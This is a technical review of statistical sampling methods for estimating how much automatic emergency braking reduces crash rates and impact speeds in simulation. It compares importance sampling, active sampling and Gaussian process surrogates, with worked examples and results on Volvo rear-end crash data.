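Compared with drawing by weight, the share of draws that end in a baseline crash rises from 6% to 28%, and the standard error at 100 draws falls from 3.5 to about 1.3 km/h. The standard error was 1.5 km/h with severity sampling and 0.9 km/h with equal chances, which benefited from the small size of the example.

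Half the draws still go to the attentive driver, who never crashes here, because an estimated 1% chance of a crash matters when the scenario makes up 85% of traffic. As more simulations of attentive drivers end without a crash, $\hat r$ falls. If the estimated crash probabilities become 0.001, 0.02, 0.95, 1 and 1 and the prediction error falls to 4 km/h, the shares become 32%, 15%, 28%, 11% and 14%. The standard error at 100 draws is then 0.9 km/h, compared with 0.67 km/h for the ideal plan.

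### What a wrong prediction costs

Because the plan changes between batches, the program has to store the plan for every batch and use the probability that applied when each result was drawn. A 2-second glance drawn by weight in the first batch, with probability 0.04, adds 0.80 / 0.04 = 20 to the numerator, whereas the same glance drawn later with probability 0.16 adds 0.80 / 0.16 = 5. The pooled numerator is the plain average of these contributions over all draws, the pooled denominator is the corresponding average, and the estimate is their ratio.

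The proof that importance sampling is right on average also applies to active sampling, almost unchanged. The plan for a batch depends on earlier results, but the analyst fixes it before drawing the batch. For any earlier results, the probabilities in the new batch therefore cancel, and each draw's expected contribution is the true numerator. The same holds for the denominator, so only the small-sample bias of the ratio remains.

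Suppose the model wrongly predicts a crash probability of 0.05 instead of 0.8 for the 2-second glance, which causes two thirds of the baseline crashes. The glance's share of the draws falls from 16% to under 5%, but each draw of it counts more than three times as much, which exactly offsets the smaller share. The estimate still centres on 25 km/h in large samples. The standard error at 100 draws rises from 1.3 to 1.8 km/h, which is still about half the standard error from drawing by weight.

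Less obviously, the early batches also add variance to the estimate. If the first ten of 100 draws follow the scenario weights and the other 90 follow the learned plan, the standard error is 1.7 km/h, compared with 1.3 if all 100 followed the learned plan. Those ten draws cause 45% of the variance, and leaving them out of the estimate would lower the standard error to 1.4. Imberg and colleagues keep them and weight each batch by its size, which cannot introduce bias because the sizes do not depend on the results. The first ten draws' share of the variance shrinks in longer runs, to about 7% with 1,000 draws.

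The formula also minimises only the error that the next batch adds, based on the model at that point. It does not allocate draws to unfamiliar scenarios just to improve later predictions. Imberg and colleagues explain that the best strategy over a whole sequence of batches may be impossible to find, since every draw affects all later plans. In practice, exploration comes from the random draw and from the prediction error, which keeps some probability on uncertain scenarios.

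An analyst can estimate how many runs to plan for by applying the standard formula for simple random sampling to a small pilot sample. Imberg and colleagues expect this estimate to exceed the number that active sampling needs, and the pilot can serve as the first batch, so it requires no extra runs. In the five-scenario example, reaching a standard error of 1 km/h would take 1,250 draws by weight, compared with about 170 under the first learned plan. The stopping rule relies on a standard error that the analyst also estimates from the draws, and Imberg and colleagues offer three methods for doing so.

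### Roots in survey sampling

Inverse probability weighting comes from survey sampling, where Neyman, Hansen and Hurwitz, Horvitz and Thompson, and others developed it between 1938 and 1952. *Optimal Subsampling Designs Under Measurement Constraints* (Imberg, 2023) describes the view behind this work, in which the values in the population are fixed and only the selection is random. The estimate is then valid whether or not any model of the population is correct. A model-based estimate can be more precise if its assumptions hold, but it is more prone to error if they do not.

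This view suits crash simulation unusually well. The simulator gives the same result every time it runs a scenario, so the outcomes are fixed. The analyst also sets the selection probabilities exactly, whereas in a survey of people some of those selected may refuse to answer.

The derivation of the plan also has a precedent in survey statistics. Isaki and Fuller (1982) defined the anticipated variance of an estimate as its sampling variance averaged over the populations possible under a model. Active sampling minimises this variance for each batch, using a machine-learning model to predict the possible outcomes.

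### Roots in active learning

The repeated retraining comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses its own training examples. Active learning is usually used to train a good predictor when labels are expensive, for instance because an expert has to supply them. A common rule is to request labels for the cases with the most uncertain predictions.

That rule does not by itself give a fair average. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) points out that almost all research on active learning measures a model's error by a plain average over the chosen cases, which is biased when some cases were more likely to be chosen. In the five-scenario example, a plain average over the crashes drawn under the first learned plan would be about 28 km/h instead of 25.

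Several researchers corrected this with inverse probability weights. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) traces the idea through Beygelzimer and colleagues (2009) and Chu and colleagues (2011), who worked on streams of data in which the algorithm decides about each case as it arrives. Ganti and Gray (2012) applied it to a fixed pool of cases and drew with replacement, so the same case could come up more than once. The 2022 work criticizes this approach because retraining the model on duplicates is wasteful or even impossible. This is much less of a problem for a deterministic simulator, because a repeated scenario needs no new run and the analyst can train on each result once while still counting every draw in the estimate.

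Chu and colleagues, and Ganti and Gray, drew cases in proportion to the model's uncertainty about the label, which amounts to the expected loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is likely to be. In *Optimal sampling in unbiased active learning*, Imberg, Jonasson and Axelson-Fisk (2020) proved that the best plan for estimating the total loss instead draws cases in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. If a case has a loss of 1 with probability 1% and otherwise none, its expected loss is 0.01, but the square root of its expected squared loss is 0.1. The plan for crash simulation contains $\sqrt{\hat r}$ for the same reason.

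When the aim is to train a predictor, uncertainty is not enough, even with the square root, because cases that lie far from the others have more influence on the fitted model. The researchers compared sampling rules on six data sets with two possible labels. According to Imberg's summary, their plan needed up to 23% fewer labelled cases than simple random sampling to predict equally well. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty did worse than simple random sampling on four of the six data sets.

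The link to traffic safety came from a project on videos of everyday driving. Studies that record ordinary drivers produce far more video than people can annotate by hand for details such as where the driver was looking. One American project collected over a million hours of driving data. In *Optimization of Two-Phase Sampling Designs with Application to Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2022), Imberg, Lisovskaja and colleagues used the cars' automatic recordings to choose which segments to annotate, to find out which kinds of driver behaviour are associated with dangerous events. On Swedish data, their plan required annotating up to 50% fewer segments than simple random sampling.

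The plan depended on how much the automatic recordings revealed about the behaviour in question. Imberg reports that the variance of the estimates fell by 21–48% where the recordings were informative, but could increase where they were not. The analyst had to judge beforehand whether they would be informative. Active sampling for crash simulation uses the same kind of information, known for every case on the list, but checks during the runs whether it predicts anything. The 2020 method also did this, by refitting its model after each new label.

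### Using predictions in the estimate as well

Imberg and colleagues' active sampling method uses predictions only to choose the next runs. Even if the model could predict with certainty that AEB reduces the impact speed by 50 km/h after a 5-second glance, the method would have to keep sampling that glance, because only sampled runs contribute to the estimate. Imberg and colleagues mention using predictions in the estimate itself as a possible improvement and note that survey statisticians have long used similar adjustments.

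In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) propose a method for problems such as opinion surveys and census analysis. The method collects real answers mainly where a model is uncertain and relies on the model's predictions elsewhere. Its confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the predictions.

However, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) show in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that poor estimates of the model's uncertainty can make the result of active sampling noisier than drawing every case with the same chance. They mix equal chances with the learned plan, in proportions that depend on how reliable the uncertainty estimates are, which ensures that the result is never worse than under equal chances. The $\sigma$ in the crash method has a similar moderating effect but offers no such guarantee.

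*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) improves its predictions during sampling, uses them to adjust the estimate, and proves that the adjusted estimate is unbiased even in small samples. The proof applies to the mean over a complete list of cases, but the benefit of a safety system is a ratio. An analyst would have to adjust both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio would still have some bias in small samples.

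## Estimating from a learned model of the simulator

The third approach estimates the crash rate directly from the predictions of a surrogate model, a fast imitation of the simulator. The analyst trains the surrogate on a few well-chosen simulator runs. The estimate is the total weight of all scenarios that the surrogate predicts will end in a crash, including scenarios that were never simulated.

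Estimating from a learned model can take very few runs because each run also provides information about similar scenarios. In the five-scenario example, the car stops 36 metres short when the driver is watching the road and 16 metres short after a 1-second glance. A straight line through these two results reaches zero at 1.8 seconds, so longer glances are predicted to end in a crash. This gives the correct crash rate of 6%, the combined weight of the 2-, 3- and 5-second glances. Inverse probability weighting would give an estimate of zero from the same two runs, because neither ended in a crash.

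The shortcut works because the simulator outputs a distance, not just "crash" or "no crash", and that distance changes smoothly with the glance. In real simulators the relationship is rarely a straight line, so the analyst needs a more flexible model and a measure of how far to trust its predictions.

### Predictions with an uncertainty attached

Most of this research uses Gaussian processes, which give every prediction an uncertainty. A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how similar the outcomes of two scenarios $x$ and $x'$ are likely to be. A function called the kernel expresses this assumption, and a common choice is

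$$k(x, x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(x_j - x'_j)^2}{s_j^2}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ sets how much the outcomes vary overall, and $s_j$ sets how far apart two scenarios must be in parameter $j$ before one gives little information about the other. The analyst usually chooses the values that best fit the runs made so far. If $X$ stands for those runs, $Y$ for their outcomes and $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between them, the prediction for a new scenario $x$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

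$$\mu(x) = k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,Y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the simulated outcomes. The variance is zero at a scenario that has already run and grows with distance from it. Since $Y$ does not appear in the variance, the analyst can calculate before making a run how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

For the rear-end example, let the outcome be the stopping margin, which is negative when the car needs more road than it has. With $\tau$ = 30 metres and $s$ = 2 seconds, the two harmless runs give these predictions for the other three glances:

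| Glance (s) | Weight | True margin (m) | Predicted margin (m) | Uncertainty $\sigma$ (m) | Predicted crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | −4 | −3 | 9 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.015 | −24 | −11 | 20 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.005 | −64 | −5 | 29 | 57% |

The crash probability is the share of the normal distribution that lies below zero. At 5 seconds the two runs are too far away to affect the prediction much, so it moves back towards zero, the model's starting assumption.

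### Choosing the next run

An acquisition function scores every possible scenario, and the highest-scoring one is usually run next. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* combines three selection rules. The uncertainty rule picks the scenario with the largest $\sigma$, the boundary rule favors scenarios with a predicted crash probability near 50%, and the likely-failure rule samples at random from the predicted crashes in proportion to their weights.

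In the example, the uncertainty rule picks the 5-second glance. The boundary rule does too, because 57% is the closest to 50%. This glance accounts for only one driver in 200. Multiplying either score by the scenario weight moves the choice to the 2-second glance, which the likely-failure rule also picks two times out of three. The combined method includes the weight at first and then phases it out, so that it eventually explores unlikely scenarios too.

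The developers compared the rules on an artificial problem with two separate regions of failure, using 90 runs and five repetitions. The boundary rule alone was off by 94% from the true failure probability because it kept refining the edge of one region. The likely-failure rule alone was off by 22%, although 71% of its runs ended in failure. The uncertainty rule was off by 4.4%. Using all three together reduced the error to 3.6%, but that difference is too small to mean much with five repetitions. Exploration therefore matters most for the estimate, even though it finds the fewest failures.

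Choosing runs adaptively also gave smaller errors than spreading them evenly. On three two-parameter test problems with 999 runs each, a Gaussian process trained on an even grid had errors of 58%, 26% and 0.3%. When the three rules chose the runs, the errors were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%.

For a deterministic simulator, the estimate weights the model's predictions, although the developers describe it as importance sampling. The weighting therefore cannot correct a wrong prediction, whereas it could if the weighted results came from simulation. If the model fails to predict crashes in some region, the estimate stays too low until a simulation run happens to land there.

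### The cut-in study by Gong, Feng and Pan

Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, designed a rule that aims at the crash rate itself. Let $q_i$ be the predicted crash probability of scenario $i$. The model's uncertainty about whether it crashes is $s_i = \sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}$, which is largest, at 0.5, when $q_i$ is 50%. The variance of the estimated crash rate is

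$$\sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, s_i\, s_j\, \rho_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i s_i$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two uncertain outcomes. The inequality holds because no correlation exceeds 1 and no $s_i$ exceeds 0.5. Calculating the double sum for every candidate run would be slow, so the rule uses the single sum on the right and picks the run that would reduce it most. To work this out in advance, it assumes that the run will return exactly what the model predicts. Gong and colleagues also show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing the variance is the same as maximising the information gained about the crash rate.

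In the example, $\sum_i p_i s_i$ is 0.029 after the two harmless runs. Simulating the 2-second glance would lower it to 0.005, the 3-second glance to 0.017 and the 5-second glance to 0.025, so the rule picks the 2-second glance. That run gives a margin of −4 metres, which raises the predicted crash probability of the 3-second glance from 71% to 98%, although nobody has simulated that glance.

The researchers tested the rule on cut-ins, in which another car changes lanes just in front of an automated vehicle. The scenario's two parameters are the gap at the lane change and the speed at which it is closing. Their probabilities come from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in a driving study at the University of Michigan. The other car drives at a constant 20 m/s, and a standard car-following equation, the Intelligent Driving Model, controls the automated vehicle. The outcome is the smallest gap over the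 next ten seconds.

Each test began with 16 random runs, and the rule chose the rest. After 83 runs in total, the estimate was within 10% of the true crash rate in about 70% of 200 repetitions. An earlier importance sampling method needed 121 runs to meet a similar criterion. That count doesn't include the computation for a faster model, whose results the method also used across the whole parameter space.

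The advantage over plain random simulation is much larger. When the researchers counted any gap under 3 metres as an accident, the rate was 0.15%, and their method needed 82 runs where random sampling would need about 72,000 for the same accuracy. However, the problem is very well suited to a surrogate because it has only two parameters and a smooth outcome. A 9 × 9 grid would already cover the space with 81 runs.

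### Mixing cheap and expensive simulators

Gong and colleagues then added a rough version of the simulator that takes less compute. They model the full simulator's result as the rough simulator's result plus an unknown difference, with one Gaussian process for the rough result and another for the difference. The rule divides the benefit of each possible run by the compute it needs, so it determines both the scenario and the simulator to use.

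The fast versions solved the same driving equation as the slow one, but with time steps longer than its 0.2 seconds. Computing time is measured in runs of the slow version, and the error is how far off the accident rate would be if a fast version were used alone.

| Time step of cheap version (s) | Cost of one cheap run | Error when used alone | Total cost to reach the target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
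| none | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 8% | 42 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 19% | 38 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 25% | 39 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 217% | more than 60 |

A low-fidelity simulator that was off by 25% still halved the computation, because the high-fidelity runs clustered along the crash boundary and corrected it where accuracy mattered. The crudest version showed accidents in a region where there were none. The rule used it less, even though it took little computation, with about four low-fidelity runs for each high-fidelity one, compared with eight for the 2-second version.

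The low-fidelity and high-fidelity versions in this study shared the same equation, and different simulators may agree much less. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, in two simulators. The high-fidelity one models the lidar sensor and the physics of the car, while the low-fidelity one gives the system the exact positions of obstacles. In emergency braking for a pedestrian and in cut-ins, the two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios, but almost all of these were harmless. The low-fidelity simulator reproduced only 11% of the failures found in the high-fidelity one.

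Sorokin and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict when the simulators would agree, and used the faster one only in those cases. In three hours of emergency braking tests, this found 247 failures on average, compared with 164 for a method that predicted test outcomes and 76 for the slower simulator alone. In the cut-in tests, the outcome-predicting method found fewer failures than the slower simulator alone, 88 against 129. *SimFusion* searches for failures and does not estimate a crash rate, but its results suggest that a surrogate can be a poor substitute for the simulator when crashes depend on what the sensors detect.

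### Larger problems and emergency braking

Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combined a Gaussian process with importance sampling in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. They defined near-collisions so that 1% of their 44,911 recorded driving segments qualified. The team compressed each segment to 12 numbers and trained the model on simulations that took as much computation as 50 full ones. Their rule resembles that of Gong and colleagues, with $q_i(1-q_i)$ in place of its square root. They then used the model's crash probabilities to sample about 2,250 more simulations. The final estimate used only simulated results, so it was unbiased even if the model was wrong.

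Sinha and colleagues report a variance 15 times smaller than with random sampling. But their random baseline has three times the variance that the standard formula gives for that many draws, probably because it draws segments by random scores instead of with equal chances. Compared with equal-chance sampling, the variance is about five times smaller. The plan also found 51% of the near-collisions, compared with 5% for random scores.

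Other recent work mostly uses surrogates to find dangerous scenarios. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to predict which untested scenarios may be critical. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) reuses its surrogate after the search to predict the risk of every scenario on a fine grid.

*Virtual testing of ADAS in a statistically defined operational design domain*, a 2026 student paper by Mořkovský at Brno University of Technology, applies the uncertainty, boundary and likely-failure rules to a simplified camera-based automatic emergency braking system. The simulations varied the car's speed from 30 to 100 km/h, visibility and road friction, because the European consumer tests mostly take place in ideal conditions. Mořkovský reports that the method finds the boundary between safe and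 unsafe braking with fewer simulations. However, the Gaussian process learns only from "crash" or "no crash", so it loses the information in near misses that made two runs enough in the example.

Researchers have also tried a Gaussian process on the Volvo crashes, but the 44 prototype events have no natural order, so it is unclear which of them count as neighbours.

### Proving how wrong the surrogate can be

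A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from assumptions that may be wrong. Li, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *QuantiVA*, instead measure the error of their surrogate, a small neural network that predicts the smallest distance between an automated car and other road users. They compare its predictions with the simulator's results on random runs and record the largest error, $\lambda$. With enough random runs, errors larger than $\lambda$ should be rare.

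The reasoning is simple when the test runs played no part in the training. Suppose more than 1% of scenarios had an error above $\lambda$. The chance that 688 random runs would all miss them is below $0.99^{688}$, or about 0.1%. So 688 runs are enough to say, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios have a larger error. Li and colleagues use a more general and more cautious formula,

$$K \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

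where $K$ is the number of runs, $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions and $1-\eta$ is the confidence. For the same 1% and 99.9%, it requires 1,582 runs. A program then checks mathematically whether the network's prediction minus $\lambda$ stays above a safe distance of 0.2 metres everywhere in the parameter space.

They applied the method to Interfuser, an automated driving system, in simulated scenarios with 12 parameters, eight of which describe the weather and the position of the sun. In one emergency braking scenario, the proof succeeded for the whole parameter space. In another, $\lambda$ was 8.21 metres, far too large to prove anything useful. When they split the space by the height of the sun, $\lambda$ fell to 1.32 metres in the half where the sun was higher, and the proof succeeded there. Large values of $\lambda$ also led them to a fault that sometimes made the car stop in the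 middle of the road for no reason.

This kind of bound is hard to turn into a crash rate. The cut-in accident rate was 0.15%, so a surrogate that may be badly wrong in 1% of scenarios could miss every accident. To limit such scenarios to a tenth of the accident rate, the formula would require about 105,000 runs, more than random sampling needs to estimate the rate directly.

### Correcting the predictions with simulated results

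A compromise is to start from the model's predictions and use simulated results to correct them. Zrnic and Candès do this for averages over large data sets. For crash simulation, let $z_i = r_i y_i$ be the benefit in scenario $i$, which is zero without a baseline crash, and let $\hat z_i$ be its prediction. The numerator of the mean benefit becomes

$$\sum_i p_i \hat z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{p_{i_j}\left(z_{i_j} - \hat z_{i_j}\right)}{\pi_{i_j}}$$

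The left-hand sum covers every scenario and needs no simulation. The right-hand sum uses the $n$ simulated draws to estimate the total prediction error, with inverse probability weighting. On average it equals $\sum_i p_i(z_i - \hat z_i)$, so adding the two sums cancels the predictions and leaves the true numerator, however bad the model is. The model only has to be fixed before the draw.

Suppose the model is exact for four of the five scenarios but predicts 18 km/h instead of 20 for the 2-second glance. The predictions add up to 1.42, and the correction adds 0.08 on average, which gives the true 1.50. With 100 draws under the first learned plan, the standard error of the numerator is 0.02, compared with 0.24 if the analyst uses the simulated results alone.

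A bad model, however, can make the estimate less precise than if the analyst had ignored its predictions. If the model also predicted a benefit of 5 km/h for the attentive driver, who never crashes, the standard error would rise to 0.44, though the estimate would still be right on average.

Correcting the predictions also changes which simulations are worth running. Zrnic and Candès collect data in proportion to the expected size of the prediction error, so a 5-second glance whose outcome the model predicts with certainty would need almost no runs. Active sampling uses predictions only to choose runs, so it would have to keep simulating that glance.

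Vehicle researchers have used similar corrections. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) fits regressions to the results of finished tests and estimates only the difference between the crash rate and a known quantity. *Sim2Val* (2025) treats simulations as predictions of real driving. For one measure, the closest distance to other road users at intersections, 138 real drives plus 781 simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real drives. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9.

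The gains are smaller when the predictions are weaker. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on a driving system's tests in the United States to help estimate the system's average error in predicting its own path in Germany. This cut the variance by 15–20%, equivalent to about 18–25% more test data. In a second experiment, using results from five earlier versions of a driving system cut the variance for the newest version by 38.4%. The correction completely removes any constant error in the model's predictions, so only errors that vary between scenarios add to the variance. Luo and colleagues therefore train the model to reduce that variation rather than the overall error. The training data can come from anywhere, but the tests used for the correction must be a random sample of the driving conditions being evaluated.

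## How active sampling compared with fixed plans on an emergency braking system

Learning the sampling plan is worthwhile if a model can predict the simulator well enough, and only a test can show whether it can. Imberg and colleagues compared active sampling with importance sampling, a Gaussian process and three other methods on the 44 Volvo crashes.

### The crashes and the driver model

Volvo's database covers crashes in Sweden with repair costs above €4,000. Yang and colleagues explain that the 44 prototype events come from 344 rear-end crashes between 2006 and 2017 on roads with a speed limit of at least 70 km/h. The highest impact speed an event can produce ranges from 15 to 110 km/h, with a median of 54 km/h. The AEB system came from Zenseact, which develops driver assistance software.

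The glance durations in the simulations count only the time after the critical moment, when an attentive driver would respond, so Yang and colleagues had to derive them from recordings of whole glances. They used 30-second stretches of ordinary driving in SHRP2, a large American study that recorded drivers in their own cars. They assume that the car ahead is equally likely to brake at any time, and that a driver who is watching the road at the critical moment does not look away afterwards. If a driver makes glances of lengths $L_1, L_2, \dots$ during $T$ seconds, the probability that a glance continues for more than $t$ seconds after the critical moment is then

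$$P(\text{more than } t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j \max(L_j - t,\ 0)$$

Suppose that in 100 seconds a driver makes ten glances of 1 second and one of 4.6 seconds. The driver's eyes are off the road for 14.6 seconds, so the critical moment falls within a glance 14.6% of the time. The driver looks away for more than another second only if the moment falls in the first 3.6 seconds of the long glance, which has a probability of 3.6%, so the rare long glance causes all the long delays. The 14.6% matches the real data, in which a glance of zero seconds has a probability of 0.854.

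Yang and colleagues set the braking levels by fitting a simple curve to the braking before rear-end crashes in the same study. Braking strengthens by about 20 m/s² every second, so even the hardest level takes only half a second to reach. Every prototype event gets the same range of levels, which fits earlier research that found no clear link between a situation's urgency and how hard drivers eventually braked.

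The two papers on active sampling give different braking ranges, each with 15 levels. Imberg and colleagues report 3.3 to 10.3 m/s², while Yang and colleagues report 3.75 to 10.25 m/s² in steps of 0.5. The 3.75 is probably an error, because that range would have only 14 levels, while 15 levels ending at 10.25 would start at 3.25, which rounds to 3.3. The difference does not affect the comparison, because every method drew from the same simulated runs.

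### Which scenarios cause the crashes

In *Optimal Subsampling Designs*, Imberg and colleagues report that only 4,299 of the 44,220 baseline runs end without a crash, so about 90% crash. Yang and colleagues' figure of 38.5% must therefore weight each scenario by its probability. Their lowest share for a single event, 0.04%, confirms this, since without weighting it would be less than half of one scenario out of 1,005.

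At least 62% of the weighted crash probability comes from drivers who are watching the road at the critical moment. Glances longer than zero have a combined probability of 14.6%, so they can contribute at most 14.6 of the 38.5 percentage points, leaving at least 23.9 for these drivers. Equal-chance sampling rarely draws them, so it does badly here even though nine in ten of its draws end in a crash.

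### The rival methods

| Method | How it chooses scenarios | What the estimate uses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | Equal chances | Simulated results |
| Latin hypercube sampling | Spread evenly over the parameter ranges | Simulated results |
| Leverage sampling | By influence on a fitted regression | Simulated results |
| Density sampling | By scenario weight | Simulated results |
| Severity sampling | By scenario weight times a guess at severity | Simulated results |
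| Gaussian process | By uncertainty of the prediction | Predictions for all scenarios |
| Active sampling | By the learned formula | Simulated results |

For ten runs, Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into ten strips and places the runs so that every strip contains exactly one. This avoids the gaps and clusters that occur by chance in random draws, but it does not account for how common each scenario is.

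Leverage sampling comes from research on fitting regressions to very large data sets. The leverage of a scenario measures how strongly its outcome could pull on the fitted line:

$$h_i = p_i\, x_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_j p_j\, x_j x_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ contains a constant, the glance duration and the braking level. Common and unusual scenarios both have high leverage, which the analyst can calculate without running any simulations. In the five-scenario example, leverage sampling assigns 48%, 10%, 16%, 13% and 13% of the draws to the glances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 seconds. Its standard error at 100 draws is 1.1 km/h, compared with 3.5 km/h for density sampling and 1.5 km/h for severity sampling.

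The Gaussian process is the only competing method whose estimate comes from a surrogate model. It samples scenarios with probability proportional to the uncertainty of its predictions, which encourages exploration and takes less computation than calculating the value of every possible run.

The researchers tested each method with up to 2,000 pairs of runs. Active sampling gave similar results when they replaced random forests with k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past runs, or with extreme gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

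### Results at equal numbers of runs

Simple random and Latin hypercube sampling were the least accurate overall, with similar errors. Density, severity and leverage sampling also performed similarly to one another, although severity sampling was slightly better at estimating the crash avoidance rate.

Active sampling was the most accurate method for whichever measure it was optimised for. At 2,000 pairs, its RMSE was 20–39% lower than that of importance sampling. It was significantly better than the best alternative only from about 400 pairs for the crash avoidance rate and about 700 for the mean impact speed reduction, which is harder to predict. With 500 repetitions, two RMSEs must differ by roughly 9% for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, so active sampling may have had a smaller advantage earlier, though it would matter little in practice.

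The 2022 preprint by Imberg and colleagues gives similar figures from 300 repetitions, with active sampling's RMSE 21.7–37.9% lower at 2,000 pairs. From 500 pairs upwards, active sampling needed 7.2–47.6% fewer runs for the same accuracy. With a small budget, the saving may be only about 7%, which hardly justifies a more complicated method.

### Fewer errors or fewer runs

The 2024 paper reports that active sampling needed up to 46% fewer runs than importance sampling to reach the same error. The 39% reduction in RMSE instead measures the difference in error between two methods after the same number of runs.

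A fixed plan's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Reducing it by 20% takes $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6 times as many runs, and reducing it by 39% takes $1/0.61^2$, or about 2.7 times as many. Importance sampling would therefore need about 3,100 to 5,400 pairs to match active sampling at 2,000 pairs. Active sampling would save 36–63% of the runs, compared with the reported 46%.

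The gap probably arises because the experiment stopped at 2,000 pairs. A saving of 46% means that active sampling needed about 1,080 pairs to match the error that importance sampling reached at 2,000. By the time active sampling reached 2,000 pairs itself, it had learned a better plan, so its lead was larger. An analyst who needs high accuracy may therefore save more than 46%, but this projection relies on the square-root rule because the researchers did not run importance sampling beyond 2,000 pairs.

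### How accurate 2,000 pairs are

Imberg and colleagues report that, with 2,000 pairs, active sampling has an error margin of about ±0.5 km/h for the speed reduction and ±1.0 percentage points for the crash avoidance rate, which they consider precise enough for practical use. The margin for the crash avoidance rate cannot be a 95% confidence interval, although both margins would naturally be read that way.

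The ideal plan sets a lower limit on the error. AEB prevented about 80% of the crashes, so a prevented crash is 0.2 from the mean and a crash that still happens is 0.8 from it. The average distance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The standard error of the ideal plan is this average divided by the square root of the number of draws, or 0.7 percentage points at 2,000 draws. A 95% interval of ±1.0 would require a standard error of 0.5, which no sampling plan of this kind can achieve with 2,000 draws.

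The ±1.0 must therefore be roughly one RMSE, and a 95% interval would be about ±2 points. The other results fit this reading. Density sampling should have an RMSE of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.385 \times 2000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

because 38.5% of its draws end in a crash. A reduction of 20–39% gives 0.9–1.2 points. Active sampling had thus closed about half of the gap between density sampling and the ideal plan, and even a perfect model could only have halved the error of density sampling.

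### What the 95% saving includes

Two thousand pairs are 4.5% of the 44,220, so Imberg and colleagues report a saving of about 95% compared with running them all. Most of this saving comes from sampling itself, since importance sampling with 3,100 to 5,400 pairs would also save 88–93%.

On the computer in the study, those 3,100 to 5,400 pairs would take about 3.5 to 6 hours. Active sampling would need nearly three hours for its 2,000 pairs, because each batch of ten pairs needs only 20 runs and leaves six of the 26 threads idle. Saving up to three hours may not be worth the extra programming for a single assessment, but it matters if engineers repeat the assessment for each new version of the braking software.

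Active sampling takes 60 seconds for learning, which is too short to affect this comparison because the simulations take three hours. The Gaussian process needed about 270 seconds, which is also short next to the simulation time. The overhead would matter with a very fast simulator. If each run took a hundredth of a second, all 4,000 runs would finish in 40 seconds, less time than it takes to learn the plan.

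### Repeated draws

All the methods drew with replacement, so the same scenario could come up several times and count as a new run each time. According to the 2022 preprint, this puts the rival methods at a slight disadvantage, but the effect is negligible because the sample is a small fraction of the list of scenarios.

That argument does not hold for density sampling. The 44 × 15 = 660 scenarios with a glance of zero seconds carry 85% of the weight, so about 1,700 of 2,000 draws land on them. More than half of the 2,000 draws must therefore be repeats, which need no new runs.

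Active sampling also often repeats runs with attentive drivers in events where they are likely to crash, so it too would need fewer than 2,000 distinct pairs. Without a count of distinct runs, it is unclear how much of the reported saving would remain. An analyst could also simulate all 660 scenarios once with an attentive driver, which takes 1.5% of the full computing time, and sample only the rest. This would eliminate sampling error for the 85% of traffic in which the driver is watching the road.

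### Why the Gaussian process did well on only one measure

The Gaussian process estimated the crash avoidance rate well but the mean impact speed reduction badly. AEB prevented about 80% of crashes throughout most of the parameter space, so a model that predicts little more than the average still gets the rate nearly right. Using predictions for every scenario also avoids the uneven weights in a small sample, which cause most of the error in the early rounds of the other methods.

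The speed reduction varies much more. Each prototype event has its own response surface, which shows how the outcome changes with glance and braking, and the model has to fit all 44 at once. Two thousand pairs provide only about 45 per surface. In *Optimal Subsampling Designs*, even a simple regression for the baseline impact speed needs four parameters per event (a constant, a slope for the glance, a slope for the braking and a term for their combined effect), or 176 in total. The rule for choosing runs may have added to the problem, because it is based on the model's uncertainty and does not account for how common a scenario is.

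Active sampling uses the same kind of model for an easier task, finding the influential scenarios. A rough picture of the surfaces is enough for that, and errors in the picture do not enter the estimate. Imberg and colleagues conclude that their method is superior for estimating averages because it depends less on the model, but they concede that another version of the Gaussian process might have done better. Their result is evidence against the version they tested, which lacked the rules that Gong and colleagues designed for estimating a crash rate.

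### Estimating several measures at once

Active sampling had no advantage on measures it was not optimised for. When optimised for the crash avoidance rate, for example, it estimated the speed reduction about as well as the traditional methods did. Engineers usually want several measures from one set of runs, so their overall gain would be smaller than the 39% and 46% figures.

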